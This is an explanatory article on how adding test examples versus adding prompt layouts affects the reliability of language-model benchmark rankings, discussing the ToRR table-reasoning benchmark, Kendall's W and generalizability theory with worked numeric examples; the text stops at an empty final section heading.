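# Adding test examples or adding prompts to make language-model benchmark rankings more reliable

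## What a benchmark ranking depends on, and how agreement between rankings is measured

A benchmark for language models is a collection of questions or tasks with known correct answers. Researchers run several models on the collection, score the answers and rank the models by average score. Developers use these rankings to see whether a change to a model helped, and other people use them to choose a model for a job.

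A benchmark ranking depends on the models and on choices that the benchmark's makers could have made differently. They used some of the many questions they might have written, and usually put each question to the models in a single wording and format. Using other questions or another format can change the ranking.

A benchmark maker who wants a steadier ranking can add questions or present the existing questions in more ways. New questions need new correct answers, often from experts, while new presentations reuse the existing answers. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2025) reported that in *The Mighty ToRR*, a benchmark of reasoning about tables, 50 questions in two presentations ranked models about as consistently as 100 questions in one. If this result holds in other settings, adding presentations would be especially useful where correct answers are expensive.

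### Examples, prompts and calls

A test example is a benchmark item made up of an input, such as a table with a question about it, and the correct answer, called the label. A prompt configuration, or prompt, is one way of presenting that example to a model. Prompts for the same example may differ in the wording of the instructions, the format of the data or the demonstrations, which are solved examples placed before the question. The label stays the same. A call is one run of one model on one example under one prompt.

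Software called a harness presents the examples, runs the model and extracts its answers. Scoring usually means comparing the answer with the label. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that, for at least part of the scoring, 81.3% used exact matching and 17.1% used an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers.

The scores fill a table with one cell for each combination of model, example and prompt. In a crossed design, every model answers every example under every prompt, so the number of calls is the product of the three counts. The table below has invented scores for three models, four examples and two prompts, so it has 24 cells. One prompt gives the data as comma-separated text (CSV), and the other gives it as HTML. A 1 marks a correct answer.

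| Prompt | Model | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSV | X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| CSV | Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| CSV | Z | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| HTML | X | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| HTML | Y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| HTML | Z | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Testing only with CSV gives the order X, Y, Z, but with HTML the order is Y, Z, X, so X falls from first to last. The choice of examples matters just as much here. Over both prompts, examples 1 and 2 give Z, X, Y (three, two and one correct), while examples 3 and 4 reverse that order to Y, X, Z (four, two and none). All 24 cells together put Y first with five correct, X second with four and Z last with three, but a fifth example or a third format could change that order.

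One kind of change comes from the choice of examples and the other from the table format. Z solves example 2 in both formats and Y solves it in neither, so including that example favours Z over Y regardless of format. X loses two correct answers when the same four tables are formatted as HTML.

### What an example costs and what a prompt costs

To add a test example, someone has to find or write the input, work out the right answer and check it. For FinQA, one of the ten datasets in ToRR, experts annotated questions that require multi-step calculations using the text and tables of financial reports. Many benchmark makers avoid some of this work. Bean and colleagues found that 43.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed included newly handcrafted items, 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks and 31.2% included items generated by a language model (some benchmarks did more than one of these).

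Adding a prompt for an existing example doesn't require a new label. For example, a short program can convert a table from CSV to HTML, and the correct answer stays the same. The model calls still cost money. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ran 14 models on 979 examples under 35 prompts, for a total of 479,710 calls, and paid about $2,400 at May 2025 prices, or about half a cent per call. At this rate, running one more prompt on 100 examples across all 14 models costs about $7.

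Adding 100 examples under the old prompt would take the same 1,400 calls and cost the same $7, plus the price of 100 labels. So a benchmark maker who adds prompts instead of examples, keeping the number of calls fixed, saves only the price of the labels. If an expert charged a hypothetical $20 per label, the labels would cost $2,000, more than 280 times as much as the calls.

The gap is sometimes narrower. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, note that running a very broad benchmark on a single model can cost more than $10,000 or take more than 4,000 GPU hours. Some prompts also use up labelled examples by including them as demonstrations. One ToRR dataset had only 96 labelled examples, and the researchers set aside 17 for demonstrations, leaving 79 for testing.

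### Reliability and validity

Perlitz and colleagues borrow the term "reliability" from psychological testing to describe how consistent a benchmark's result is when the random choices made in building it change. For a ranking, reliability is how closely the order stays the same when the examples or prompts are drawn again. This is separate from validity, which is how well the benchmark measures what its makers want to measure.

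A benchmark can rank models consistently without measuring the ability its user cares about. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with. A thousand such questions, each in ten wordings, might rank models very consistently, but the ranking would still mislead anyone who wanted a model for arithmetic with larger numbers, and adding more wordings would not help.

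Evidence that a benchmark is valid has to come from outside it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classical criteria. Convergent validity requires that scores on different benchmarks for the same ability, such as MATH and FrontierMath for mathematical reasoning, rise and fall together. Discriminant validity requires that the correlations also distinguish that ability from others. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% of articles offered some evidence that their benchmark measured the intended ability. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so readers of most of these articles cannot judge whether a small lead would hold on another sample of examples. NIST, the American standards institute, took comments until March 2026 on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*,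 which describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

### Kendall's W

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use Kendall's W, also called the coefficient of concordance, to measure how well several rankings agree. It is computed from each model's total rank across k rankings of the same n models, where rank 1 is the best. If all the rankings agree, the totals are spread as widely as possible, from k for the best model and 2k for the next up to nk for the last. If the rankings share no common order, each model gets a mixture of high and low ranks, and the totals are close to their mean, k(n + 1)/2.

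Let S be the sum of the squared deviations of the totals from that mean. Under perfect agreement S reaches its largest possible value, k²(n³ − n)/12. W is S as a fraction of this maximum:

W = 12S / (k²(n³ − n))

In *The Statistical Analysis of Ranked Data*, a report for the United States Air Force, Rider (1952) works through an example in which three judges rank five objects. The judges can stand for three versions of a benchmark and the objects for five models.

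| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Ranking 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Ranking 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 9 | 5 | 10 | 13 |

The mean total is 9, and the deviations from it are −1, 0, −4, 1 and 4. Their squares add up to S = 34. With k = 3 and n = 5, W = (12 × 34) / (9 × 120) = 0.38.

A value of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 looks like modest agreement. It is hardly any. The reason lies in the link between W and the Spearman correlation, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two lists of ranks: 1 when they are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If r is the mean Spearman correlation over all pairs of rankings, then, as Rider states in equivalent form,

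r = (kW − 1) / (k − 1)

In the example, the three pairs have correlations of 0.4, −0.3 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.07, which matches the formula. Rankings in random order have an expected r of zero, so their expected W is 1/k. For three rankings that is 0.33, and the example's 0.38 is barely higher. The two prompts in the toy table agree less than two random rankings would on average. Their rank totals are 4 for X, 3 for Y and 5 for Z, so S = 2 and W = 0.25, compared with an expected 0.5, and r is −0.5.

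Values of W can therefore be compared only when they are based on the same number of rankings. A mean correlation r of 0.4 gives W = 0.70 with two rankings and W = 0.42 with thirty. With thirty rankings, the chance level is 0.03 and W is close to r, so W is easier to interpret in studies that use many rankings. A W of zero does not mean that every ranking contradicts every other, because, as Rider points out, two rankings can be exact opposites but a third cannot be the opposite of both.

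W can be statistically significant even when the rankings barely agree. According to NAG's *g08daf (concordance_kendall)*, the manual page for a program that computes W, k(n − 1)W approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom when k rankings of n models are random and n is above 7. For thirty rankings of 14 models, any W above about 0.06 therefore passes a 5% significance test. Such a result rules out pure chance, but a benchmark with W = 0.06 would be useless for choosing a model.

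Models tested on few examples often get equal scores, and tied models are usually each given the average of the ranks they occupy. Suppose that two rankings both put X first and Y and Z tied behind it, so that the ranks are 1, 2.5 and 2.5 each time. The rankings are identical, so W should be 1, but the formula above gives 0.75 because the tie narrows the spread of the rank totals. The correction that NAG describes subtracts kT from the maximum value of S, where T is the sum of (t³ − t)/12 over every group of t tied models in every ranking. In this example, the correction lowers the maximum from 8 to 6, which equals S, so W is 1.

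Kendall's tau also measures agreement, but only between two rankings. It is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. For the CSV and HTML rankings in the toy table, tau is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33. Perlitz and colleagues use tau to compare the ranking from a smaller or altered benchmark with the original ranking.

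### Drawing the benchmark again

Nobody builds the same benchmark thirty times over to see whether the ranking holds. Researchers imitate the repetition with a score table they have already filled. To find the reliability of a benchmark with N examples and P prompts, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Draw N examples and P prompts at random from the full table.
2. Average each model's scores over the drawn cells and rank the models.
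3. Repeat both steps until there are 30 rankings.
4. Compute W for the 30 rankings.

Doing this for many values of N and P shows how agreement grows as each increases, and it needs no further calls. In the toy table, drawing examples 1 and 2 with both prompts ranks the models in the opposite order from drawing examples 3 and 4 with both prompts. Each model's ranks then add up to 4, so W is 0. Outside machine learning, *Item-Score Reliability as a Selection Tool in Test Construction* uses W in the same way, applying it to the orderings that a method for selecting test items produced over 1,000 data sets.

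The size of the pool limits what such an experiment can show. Two random draws of 50 examples from a pool of 100 share 25 on average, and two draws of 90 share 81. If each draw takes all 100, the examples are identical every time and cannot cause any disagreement. As the draws get larger, W therefore rises partly because they overlap more, and it overstates how stable the ranking would be on entirely new examples.

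Perlitz and colleagues use the bootstrap, which eases this problem by allowing the same example to be drawn more than once, so a sample as large as the pool repeats some examples and omits others. They drew 1,000 such samples for each design choice, but still describe the result as an approximation based on the data at hand. They judged the method unworkable for prompts because HELM, the broad benchmark they studied, had only three sets of demonstrations, too few to represent all the prompts someone might have used.

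W also depends on which models are in the comparison. If two models are equally good, each draw puts one or the other ahead at random, so over many draws their average ranks are equal and W is close to 0. Adding a third model that always comes last makes the average ranks 1.5, 1.5 and 3 and raises W to 0.75, although the benchmark is no better at separating the first two. A low W may therefore mean that the benchmark is noisy, or only that the models are close in ability. In ToRR, three of the 14 models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3) share the top overall score of 0.50, so there is no reason to expect a stable order among them. Perlitz and colleagues also found that neighbouring models in HELM often swapped places, even with all of the examples. For models two places apart, a quarter of the computation was enough to bring the average rate of such swaps under 5%.

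Rankings can agree closely with one another and still all be wrong. Quade (1972), in *Average internal rank correlation*, calls the mean correlation among a set of rankings "internal" to distinguish it from their correlation with a fixed outside ranking. W is a rescaled version of the internal correlation, so it does not measure whether the order is correct, and an error common to all the draws leaves it unchanged or even raises it. This could happen with SciGen, a ToRR dataset in which models describe tables from scientific articles. Its creators reported that none of the automatic metrics they evaluated agreed with human judgement. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues score it with ROUGE, which counts the overlap in wording between a model's text and a reference text. If ROUGE scores the wrong models higher on SciGen, it does so in every draw of examples and under every table format, and W could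 approach 1 for a ranking that human readers would reject.

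## The experiment in which a second prompt matched a doubled test set

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues built ToRR to measure how well language models reason about tables and how much their scores depend on a table's layout. In a further analysis of the same scores, they found that a second prompt could match a doubled test set, a result they report in a single sentence. How strong this evidence is depends on what they varied, what they kept fixed and how they drew their samples.

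### Fourteen models, ten datasets and 35 prompts

The 14 models come from seven families: Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1, Qwen2 and Mistral. All were available by the end of 2024. They include small models, such as Mistral 7B, and some of the leading models of that time.

The researchers took 100 examples from each of ten datasets, except for the fact-checking part of TableBench, where they had only 79. The table below gives the range of the 14 models' scores on each dataset, averaged over all prompts. The last column gives the largest change in any one model's score between table formats. Scores run from 0 to 1.

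| Dataset | Task | Lowest and highest model score | Largest change between formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | Calculations from financial reports | 0.04–0.47 | 0.06 |
| TableBench, numerical reasoning | Questions that need calculation | 0.10–0.42 | 0.11 |
| TableBench, data analysis | Questions about trends and causes | 0.16–0.33 | 0.07 |
| TableBench, fact checking | Questions of fact about a table | 0.52–0.73 | 0.23 |
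| WikiTQ | Questions about Wikipedia tables | 0.62–0.92 | 0.09 |
| TabFact | Judging a statement against a table | 0.55–0.86 | 0.09 |
| QTSumm | Summaries that answer a query | 0.34–0.43 | 0.10 |
| SciGen | Descriptions of scientific tables | 0.09–0.17 | 0.06 |
| NumericNLG | Descriptions of scientific tables | 0.11–0.19 | 0.07 |
| TURL | Naming the type of data in a column | 0.18–0.68 | 0.17 |

An invented table with two rows looks like this in CSV:

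```
Item,Price,Stock
lamp,40,12
chair,95,3
```

In the JSON layout that ToRR uses, the same table becomes:

```
{"0": {"Item": "lamp", "Price": "40", "Stock": "12"},
 "1": {"Item": "chair", "Price": "95", "Stock": "3"}}
```

The question "Which item costs more?" has the same answer in both formats. The other five formats are HTML, Markdown, a layout with numbered rows, Python code that builds the table, and a plain string of cells with nothing marking where rows end. The researchers used each format with the original table and four altered versions: rows shuffled, columns shuffled, rows and columns swapped, and empty rows inserted. Seven formats and five versions of the table make 35 prompts.

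The wording of the instructions didn't change within a dataset, so a second prompt in this experiment always means a second table layout.

Each prompt also contained five demonstrations (one for WikiTQ, whose tables are long). The researchers drew new demonstrations for each test example but kept them the same when they changed the table layout. This gives new examples a small advantage over new prompts, because demonstrations that happen to mislead a model on one example remain in the prompt when the layout changes, whereas another example comes with other demonstrations.

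The models used greedy decoding, which means that they always output the most probable next token (a piece of a word), so running the same input twice should give nearly the same answer. The researchers limited answers to 512 tokens, and their question-answering prompts asked for only the answer. The results therefore come from models that did not reason at length before answering.

### Different formats suited different models

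For each example, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues took the difference between a model's best and worst scores across the 35 prompts. This difference averaged 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the steadiest model, and 0.51 for Mixtral 8x7B, the least steady. These averages exaggerate how much the models usually vary, because on a right-or-wrong question the difference is 1 even if only one of the 35 answers is right or only one is wrong. Still, even the best models sometimes got a question right in one layout and wrong in another.

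The researchers counted how often each format beat the others on the same example. Across all models and datasets combined, no format was consistently better than the rest. Even the plain string of cells, which a person would struggle to read, did not do much worse. The four structural changes also had no consistent effect and moved models' overall scores by only 0.03 on average.

The choice of table format can change the ranking only if it affects some models' scores more than others', as it did in ToRR. Llama 3.1 405B tended to do best when the table was given as Python code, while GPT-4o did about equally well with all seven formats. On the fact-checking part of TableBench, the score of Llama 3.1 405B varied by 0.23 between formats, and that of DeepSeek-V3 by only 0.03. The best and worst of the 14 models are only 0.21 apart on that dataset, so changing the format could move Llama above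 most of the other models.

Most differences were smaller. Averaged over models and datasets, the difference between a model's best and worst formats was about 0.05. A difference of that size can still reorder several models whose scores are close.

### Agreement rose with more prompts, but unevenly

To see the effect on rankings, the researchers computed Kendall's W, a measure of agreement, for rankings from 30 random sets of prompts. Agreement was generally low when each set held a single prompt. Going from one prompt to ten raised W by more than 0.35 on average, and most of the gain came between about two and eight prompts.

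The benefit of adding prompts varied widely between datasets. On FinQA, W rose from 0.35 with one prompt to 0.93 with eleven. On NumericNLG it rose only from 0.29 to 0.54, so even rankings averaged over eleven prompts often disagreed. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that rankings on the harder reasoning tasks depend less on the prompt, since FinQA and the data-analysis and numerical parts of TableBench had the highest agreement.

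Rankings may also be less stable when the models' scores are close together. On NumericNLG, ten of the 14 models score between 0.17 and 0.19, so a tiny change in score can move a model several places. FinQA scores range from 0.04 to 0.47, which makes the order easier to reproduce. The spread of scores cannot fully explain the difference in stability, because TURL has an even wider range than FinQA and its rankings were still among the less stable ones.

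The starting W of 0.35 for FinQA is hard to reconcile with the scores in the same paper. Llama 3.1 8B (0.04), Mistral 7B (0.19) and Mixtral 8x7B (0.20) were far behind the other eleven models, the lowest of which had 0.28, and no model's score changed by more than 0.06 between formats. If those three always took the last three places, with Llama 8B last, W would be above 0.5 even if the other eleven came in a completely random order each time. Scores under a single prompt can vary more than these averages by format, but probably not enough to bring W down to 0.35.

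One explanation is that each ranking behind this curve used far fewer than 100 examples. The paper gives the number of prompt sets for the curve but not the number of examples. The curve for all ten datasets combined also suggests this, because a ranking averaged over ten times as many examples should be steadier, yet that curve lies at or near the bottom of the individual curves. If the rankings did use few examples, the curve exaggerates how much a 100-example ranking depends on its prompt, and part of the rise to 0.93 comes from averaging more answers. Stanford (2025) released a separate results file for each of the 35 FinQA prompts, so other researchers should be able to check this by recomputing the one-prompt rankings.

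These curves also compare results from different numbers of calls, because ten prompts need ten times as many as one. They show that extra prompts help, but not whether using the same calls on new examples would have helped more.

### Fifty examples twice or 100 examples once

For that comparison, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues varied the number of examples and the number of prompts, and averaged W over the datasets. W rose with both. They report, for instance, that 50 examples with two prompts gave "similar reliability" to 100 examples with one prompt.

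A benchmark maker who wants to act on this result has to accept four statements:

1. A new table layout leaves the correct answer unchanged.
2. Fifty examples in two layouts cost less than 100 examples in one.
3. The two designs rank models about equally consistently.
4. They would also do so with examples from outside ToRR's pool.

The correct answer nearly always stays the same across the seven formats, which only write the same cells in different ways. Structural changes are more likely to alter it. Shuffling the rows, for example, may change the answer to a question about the first row. The researchers acknowledge that their changes may have made a few labels wrong, but a limited human check suggested that such cases were rare.

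Testing 50 examples with two layouts takes 100 calls per model, the same as testing 100 examples with one, so it saves only 50 labels. A team that already has 100 labelled examples saves nothing by dropping half of them. It could test all 100 with a second layout as well and get a steadier ranking than either design gives, but that would take 200 calls per model.

The evidence that the two designs are equally consistent is weak. It is one comparison on a curve averaged over datasets, and the text gives no value of W for either design. The designs described as "similar" could therefore differ by enough to matter to a benchmark maker.

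The average may also hide opposite results on different datasets. In a separate analysis, the researchers resampled each dataset's examples many times with the bootstrap. Scores stayed stable on NumericNLG but varied a good deal on the numerical part of TableBench. The researchers attribute this to the questions, which are much alike in NumericNLG and widely varied in the numerical part of TableBench. But NumericNLG rankings depended heavily on the prompt, while rankings on the numerical part of TableBench were among the least affected by it.

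This suggests that a second layout would help more than 50 new examples on NumericNLG, but less than 50 new examples on the numerical part of TableBench. If prompts helped more on half of the datasets and examples helped more on the other half, the average could show a tie even though no single dataset had one. A benchmark maker with one kind of question needs the result for that kind, but the paper reports this comparison only for the average.

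A single comparison also doesn't show how many test examples extra prompts can replace. There must be a limit, because a ranking based on four questions depends heavily on which four they are, however many prompt layouts are used. The paper's simple explanation for the value of extra prompts, that more data points give a better picture of a model's behaviour, doesn't account for this limit. If only the number of data points mattered, four examples in 25 layouts would do as well as 25 examples in four layouts or 100 examples in one. The limit depends on how much models differ in which examples they get wrong, compared with how much they differ in which prompts work best for them.

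### Drawing from a pool of 100 examples

The researchers took all their draws from the same 100 examples per dataset. CRFM's *Reproducing Leaderboards*, a guide from the Stanford centre that runs HELM, specifies the same number for rerunning ToRR, but 1,000 examples for several other leaderboards. With such a small pool, it matters whether a draw could include the same example more than once (drawing with replacement).

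If the researchers drew examples without replacement, every draw of 100 was the entire pool, so any disagreement among the 30 rankings from 100 examples and one prompt came from the prompts alone. The rankings from 50 examples and two prompts differed in both their examples and their prompts.

The paper says that the researchers sampled examples and prompts at random, but not whether they did so with or without replacement. They used the bootstrap, which draws with replacement, in a separate analysis of how well each dataset distinguishes between models. The paper's sample code doesn't show which method they used either, because it only runs one model on ToRR and prints its scores, using IBM's *Unitxt*, a library for preparing test data and scoring models. The fact-checking part of TableBench has only 79 examples, so the researchers could not have drawn 100 different ones. They must have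 repeated examples, stopped at 79 or left that dataset out of the average for 100-example samples.

Drawing without replacement from a fixed pool of 100 examples helps both designs by about the same amount, even though the 100-example design's questions never change. The random variance that the choice of examples adds to a model's score is inversely proportional to the number of examples. If this variance is 1 unit for 100 newly written examples, it is 2 units for 50. With draws from the pool, it falls to 0 units for 100 examples, because every draw is the same, and to 1 unit for 50, because the draws overlap. The difference between the designs is 1 unit either way, so two designs that tie on draws from the pool should also come close to a tie on new examples.

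If the researchers drew examples without replacement, W for 100 examples and one prompt measures only how well rankings agree when the same 100 questions appear in different layouts. Another team that wrote its own questions should then expect less agreement.

The same check applies to the 35 prompts. Drawing them without replacement understates the variance that comes from prompts by the fraction of the pool in each draw. This is about 3% for one prompt and 6% for two, so it hardly affects the comparison between 50 examples with two prompts and 100 with one. For eleven prompts it is 31%, and two draws share three or four prompts on average, so some of FinQA's rise to 0.93 may come from overlap. If every draw used all 35 prompts and the same examples, W would be exactly 1 for any models with different scores, however sensitive they were to layout.

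The 35 prompts combine seven formats with five versions of the table, so many of them are similar. Two prompts drawn at random share a format about 12% of the time and a version of the table about 18% of the time. The reported result is an average over such pairs. A benchmark maker might do better than this average by choosing two very different layouts, or worse by using CSV twice with a few empty rows added the second time. The paper does not separate these cases, and a much larger pool of layouts would not separate them by itself.

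### What the authors claim for other tasks

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues write that the approach "may generalize to other tasks" and cite three earlier works on evaluating language models in support. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that it "may be applied in other ways as well". Neither version tests the trade-off between prompts and examples on anything but tables.

ToRR also covers only some of the tasks people do with tables. Its tables all fit in the prompt along with the demonstrations, and it leaves out tasks in which a model has to search for the data or run code. It excludes tables with nested headings, which are harder to convert between formats. The result may hold for the omitted tasks, but models could fail there for reasons unrelated to layout, such as a bad search, and a second format would do little to average out those failures.

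Adding prompts is unusually easy with tables because a program can lay out the same content in dozens of ways. A short arithmetic problem or a question about a legal case has no rows to shuffle and no CSV version, so a second prompt would have to change the wording of the instructions or the demonstrations. ToRR held both of these constant whenever it changed the prompt.

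## How ranking error falls as examples and prompts are added

Educational researchers solved a similar problem for essay exams, where a person's mark depends on the topic and on who reads the essay. Their solution applies almost unchanged to benchmarks, where it can help us work out how many test examples extra prompts can replace.

### Splitting a score into parts

Generalizability theory solves this problem by dividing the variance in a table of scores into parts with different causes, then predicting how each part would shrink in a larger test. Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam set out the theory in a 1972 book, and Robert Brennan extended it in a 2001 book. The handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) treats it as one of three prominent theories of reliability and measurement error.

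Brennan's *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (2003) explains the method with an invented writing test in which everyone writes on every topic and every reader marks every essay. Some people write better than others (a variance of 0.25), some topics are harder (0.06) and some readers are stricter (0.02). People also differ in which topics suit them (0.15) and in which readers mark them generously (0.04). Readers do not differ in which topics they mark harshly (0.00). The remaining variance is 0.12.

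In a benchmark, models take the place of the people, test examples the place of the topics, and prompts the place of the readers. One model's score on one example under one prompt is then a sum of eight terms:

score = overall mean + model + example + prompt + (model × example) + (model × prompt) + (example × prompt) + residual

The ranking of two models depends only on the difference between their scores. If both models answer the same examples under the same prompts, the overall mean, the example term, the prompt term and the example-by-prompt term are the same for both and cancel. If a table format lowers one model's score more than the other's, the extra drop belongs to the model-by-prompt term, which does not cancel.

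The toy table of three models, four examples and two formats shows that rankings can change even when average difficulty does not. Together, the models gave six correct answers in CSV and six in HTML, and each example received three correct answers, yet changing either the format or the example reordered the models.

Three sources of ranking error remain after the cancellation:

- A, the model-by-example variance, is how much models differ in which examples they find hard.
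- B, the model-by-prompt variance, is how much they differ in which prompts suit them.
- C, the residual variance, is what is left for one model, example and prompt, including randomness in the answer.

With N examples and P prompts in a crossed design, the error variance of a model's average score, relative to the other models, is

error = A/N + B/P + C/(NP)

An example that is unusually hard for a model stays hard under every prompt, so only averaging over more examples reduces this error, and A is divided by N alone. Similarly, a prompt that works unusually badly for a model does so on every example, so B is divided by P alone. The residual is different in every cell of the table, so C is divided by the number of cells. The variance of the gap between two models is twice this total, because each model contributes its own error.

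This formula applies only to comparisons between models. Judging whether a model's accuracy exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 90%, also requires including the shared terms, since an easy set of examples could raise every model above the threshold. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models to rate learners' English, makes the same distinction between parts that reorder the scores and parts that move them all together. In Brennan's writing test with three topics and two readers, the error variance is 0.09 for ranking people and 0.12 for judging their absolute level.

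C combines randomness, which could change the answer if the same call ran again, with lasting quirks in how one model handles one example in one format. Repeating the call averages out only the randomness, while adding a prompt averages out some of both and also reduces the B term. In Kishore's simulated data, running one model five times with one prompt raised reliability from 0.74 to 0.78, while running it once with each of four prompts raised it to 0.84. ToRR's models used greedy decoding, so its C is probably mostly lasting quirks.

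Researchers can estimate all three variances from a crossed table by analysis of variance. The residual mean square estimates C. Subtracting it from the model-by-example mean square and dividing by P gives A, and subtracting it from the model-by-prompt mean square and dividing by N gives B. If the table has only one prompt, researchers cannot separate B from real differences between the models, because they cannot distinguish a model that happens to do well with that prompt from a better model.

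### From error to reliability

The same error matters more when the models are close together. Let V be the true variance between models, meaning the variance of the scores they would get if they answered every admissible example under every admissible prompt. Reliability is the share of V in the total:

reliability = V / (V + error)

Brennan's writing test has a reliability of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74. This ratio is approximately the expected correlation between scores from two versions of a test built from separate random draws. It is therefore close to the mean rank correlation underlying Kendall's W if the models' true scores are spread fairly evenly.

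Like W, V depends on which models are in the comparison. The 14 average scores that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report have a standard deviation of about 0.12 on FinQA and 0.03 on NumericNLG, which makes V some 17 times larger on FinQA. An error variance of 0.0025 would give a reliability of 0.85 with the FinQA spread and 0.26 with the NumericNLG spread. (The actual errors probably differ too, because the two datasets use different scoring methods.)

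### When a second prompt equals twice the examples

Suppose a benchmark has 50 examples and one prompt. Its error is A/50 + B + C/50. Its makers can double the number of calls in two ways:

- 50 examples with two prompts give A/50 + B/2 + C/100.
- 100 examples with one prompt give A/100 + B + C/100.

Both designs have 100 cells per model, so their C terms are equal. The second prompt lowers the error by B/2 and the extra examples lower it by A/100, so the designs have equal error only when A = 50B. The extra examples lower the error more if A is larger than 50B, and the second prompt does if A is smaller.

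From any starting point, doubling the prompts reduces the error more than doubling the examples if B/P is larger than A/N, and less if it is smaller. A benchmark maker therefore needs to know which part of the current error is larger. Knowing only that models are sensitive to prompts is not enough, because they may be even more sensitive to the choice of examples.

If the "similar reliability" of ToRR's two designs means that they tied, A was about 50 times B when averaged over its datasets. With that ratio, doubling the examples and adding a second prompt would help equally starting from 50 examples and one prompt. Still starting from one prompt, doubling the examples would help more at 25 examples, and adding a prompt would help more at 200. Starting from 50 examples and two prompts, doubling the examples would help more than doubling the prompts, because B/2 is smaller than A/50.

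This example uses invented values of A = 0.05, B = 0.001 and C = 0.10, so A is 50 times B. The last column assumes V = 0.01, meaning the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.10.

| Examples | Prompts | A/N | B/P | C/(NP) | Error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 | 0.0040 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0025 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 | 0.0025 | 0.80 |
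| 100 | 2 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0013 | 0.88 |
| 50 | unlimited | 0.0010 | 0 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.91 |
| unlimited | 1 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.91 |

With 50 examples, adding a second prompt lowers the error by 0.0015, and adding eight more lowers it by only another 0.0012. At ten prompts, most of the remaining error comes from the examples. Using 100 examples and two prompts gives almost the same error as using 50 examples and ten prompts, but takes 200 calls per model instead of 500.

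Even the smaller errors in the table are large compared with the gaps between neighbouring models. An error of 0.0025 means that the gap between two models has a standard error of seven percentage points. With 50 examples and ten prompts, the standard error is still about five points.

### Two floors

As prompts are added, the error falls toward a floor of A/N, and as examples are added, it falls toward a floor of B/P. In the table both floors are 0.0010, so 50 examples with unlimited prompts rank models as well as unlimited examples with one prompt. Adding prompts helps this much only if B is as large as A/50.

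Suppose instead that B is 0.0001, a tenth as large, while A and C stay the same. Fifty examples with unlimited prompts still have an error of 0.0010. With one prompt and N examples, the error is now 0.15/N + 0.0001, which reaches 0.0010 at about 167 examples. Adding prompts to 50 labeled examples therefore can't reduce the error below that of about 167 examples with one prompt. Adding a second prompt also compares less favorably with doubling the examples than before, because 50 examples with two prompts have an error of about 0.0021, against 0.0016 for 100 examples with one.

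Most of the remaining benefit comes from averaging out the residual, not from prompts suiting particular models. Even if B were zero, unlimited prompts on 50 examples would match 150 examples with one prompt. Better rankings with extra prompts therefore don't show that some formats strongly favor particular models, because the first prompt's answers may have been noisy.

Psychologists encounter the same floors when a sample of people responds to a sample of pictures or words. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, calculated statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference between two conditions, for experiments with 8 or 32 pictures and up to 4,096 participants. Power rose with more participants but levelled off below 1, sometimes far below when the pictures were few or varied a lot. They write that many researchers expect adequate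 power if they have enough participants. In one field they mention, the average study had 80 participants and only 12 items.

When one sample is much smaller than the other, Judd and colleagues recommend adding to the smaller one. This advice depends on the two sources of variance being about equal. It would favour adding prompts in most benchmarks, which have hundreds of examples and one prompt. In the worked example, however, A is 50 times B. At that ratio, a benchmark with 20 examples and one prompt would gain more from new examples than from new prompts.

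Adding prompts becomes more worthwhile once no more examples are available. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) compared ways to use a fixed number of model calls on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The best plan used every question in the pool before adding prompts. It ended with about half as much error as a plan with one prompt, which stopped improving when the questions ran out. Messing measured error in estimated accuracy, which includes effects shared across models. Those effects cancel in a ranking, so the gain for a ranking could be smaller.

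B counts as error only if the ranking is supposed to hold under other prompts. A company that will always send tables as CSV may want to know which model is best with CSV, so doing especially well with CSV is a real advantage for a model. In the worked example, moving B from the error into the true variance raises the reliability of 50 examples and one prompt from 0.71 to 0.79 with the same data, but the ranking then applies only to that prompt. Brennan shows the same effect in the writing test, where reliability rises from 0.74 to 0.88 if the three essay topics are the only ones of interest.

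### A prediction for ToRR's curves

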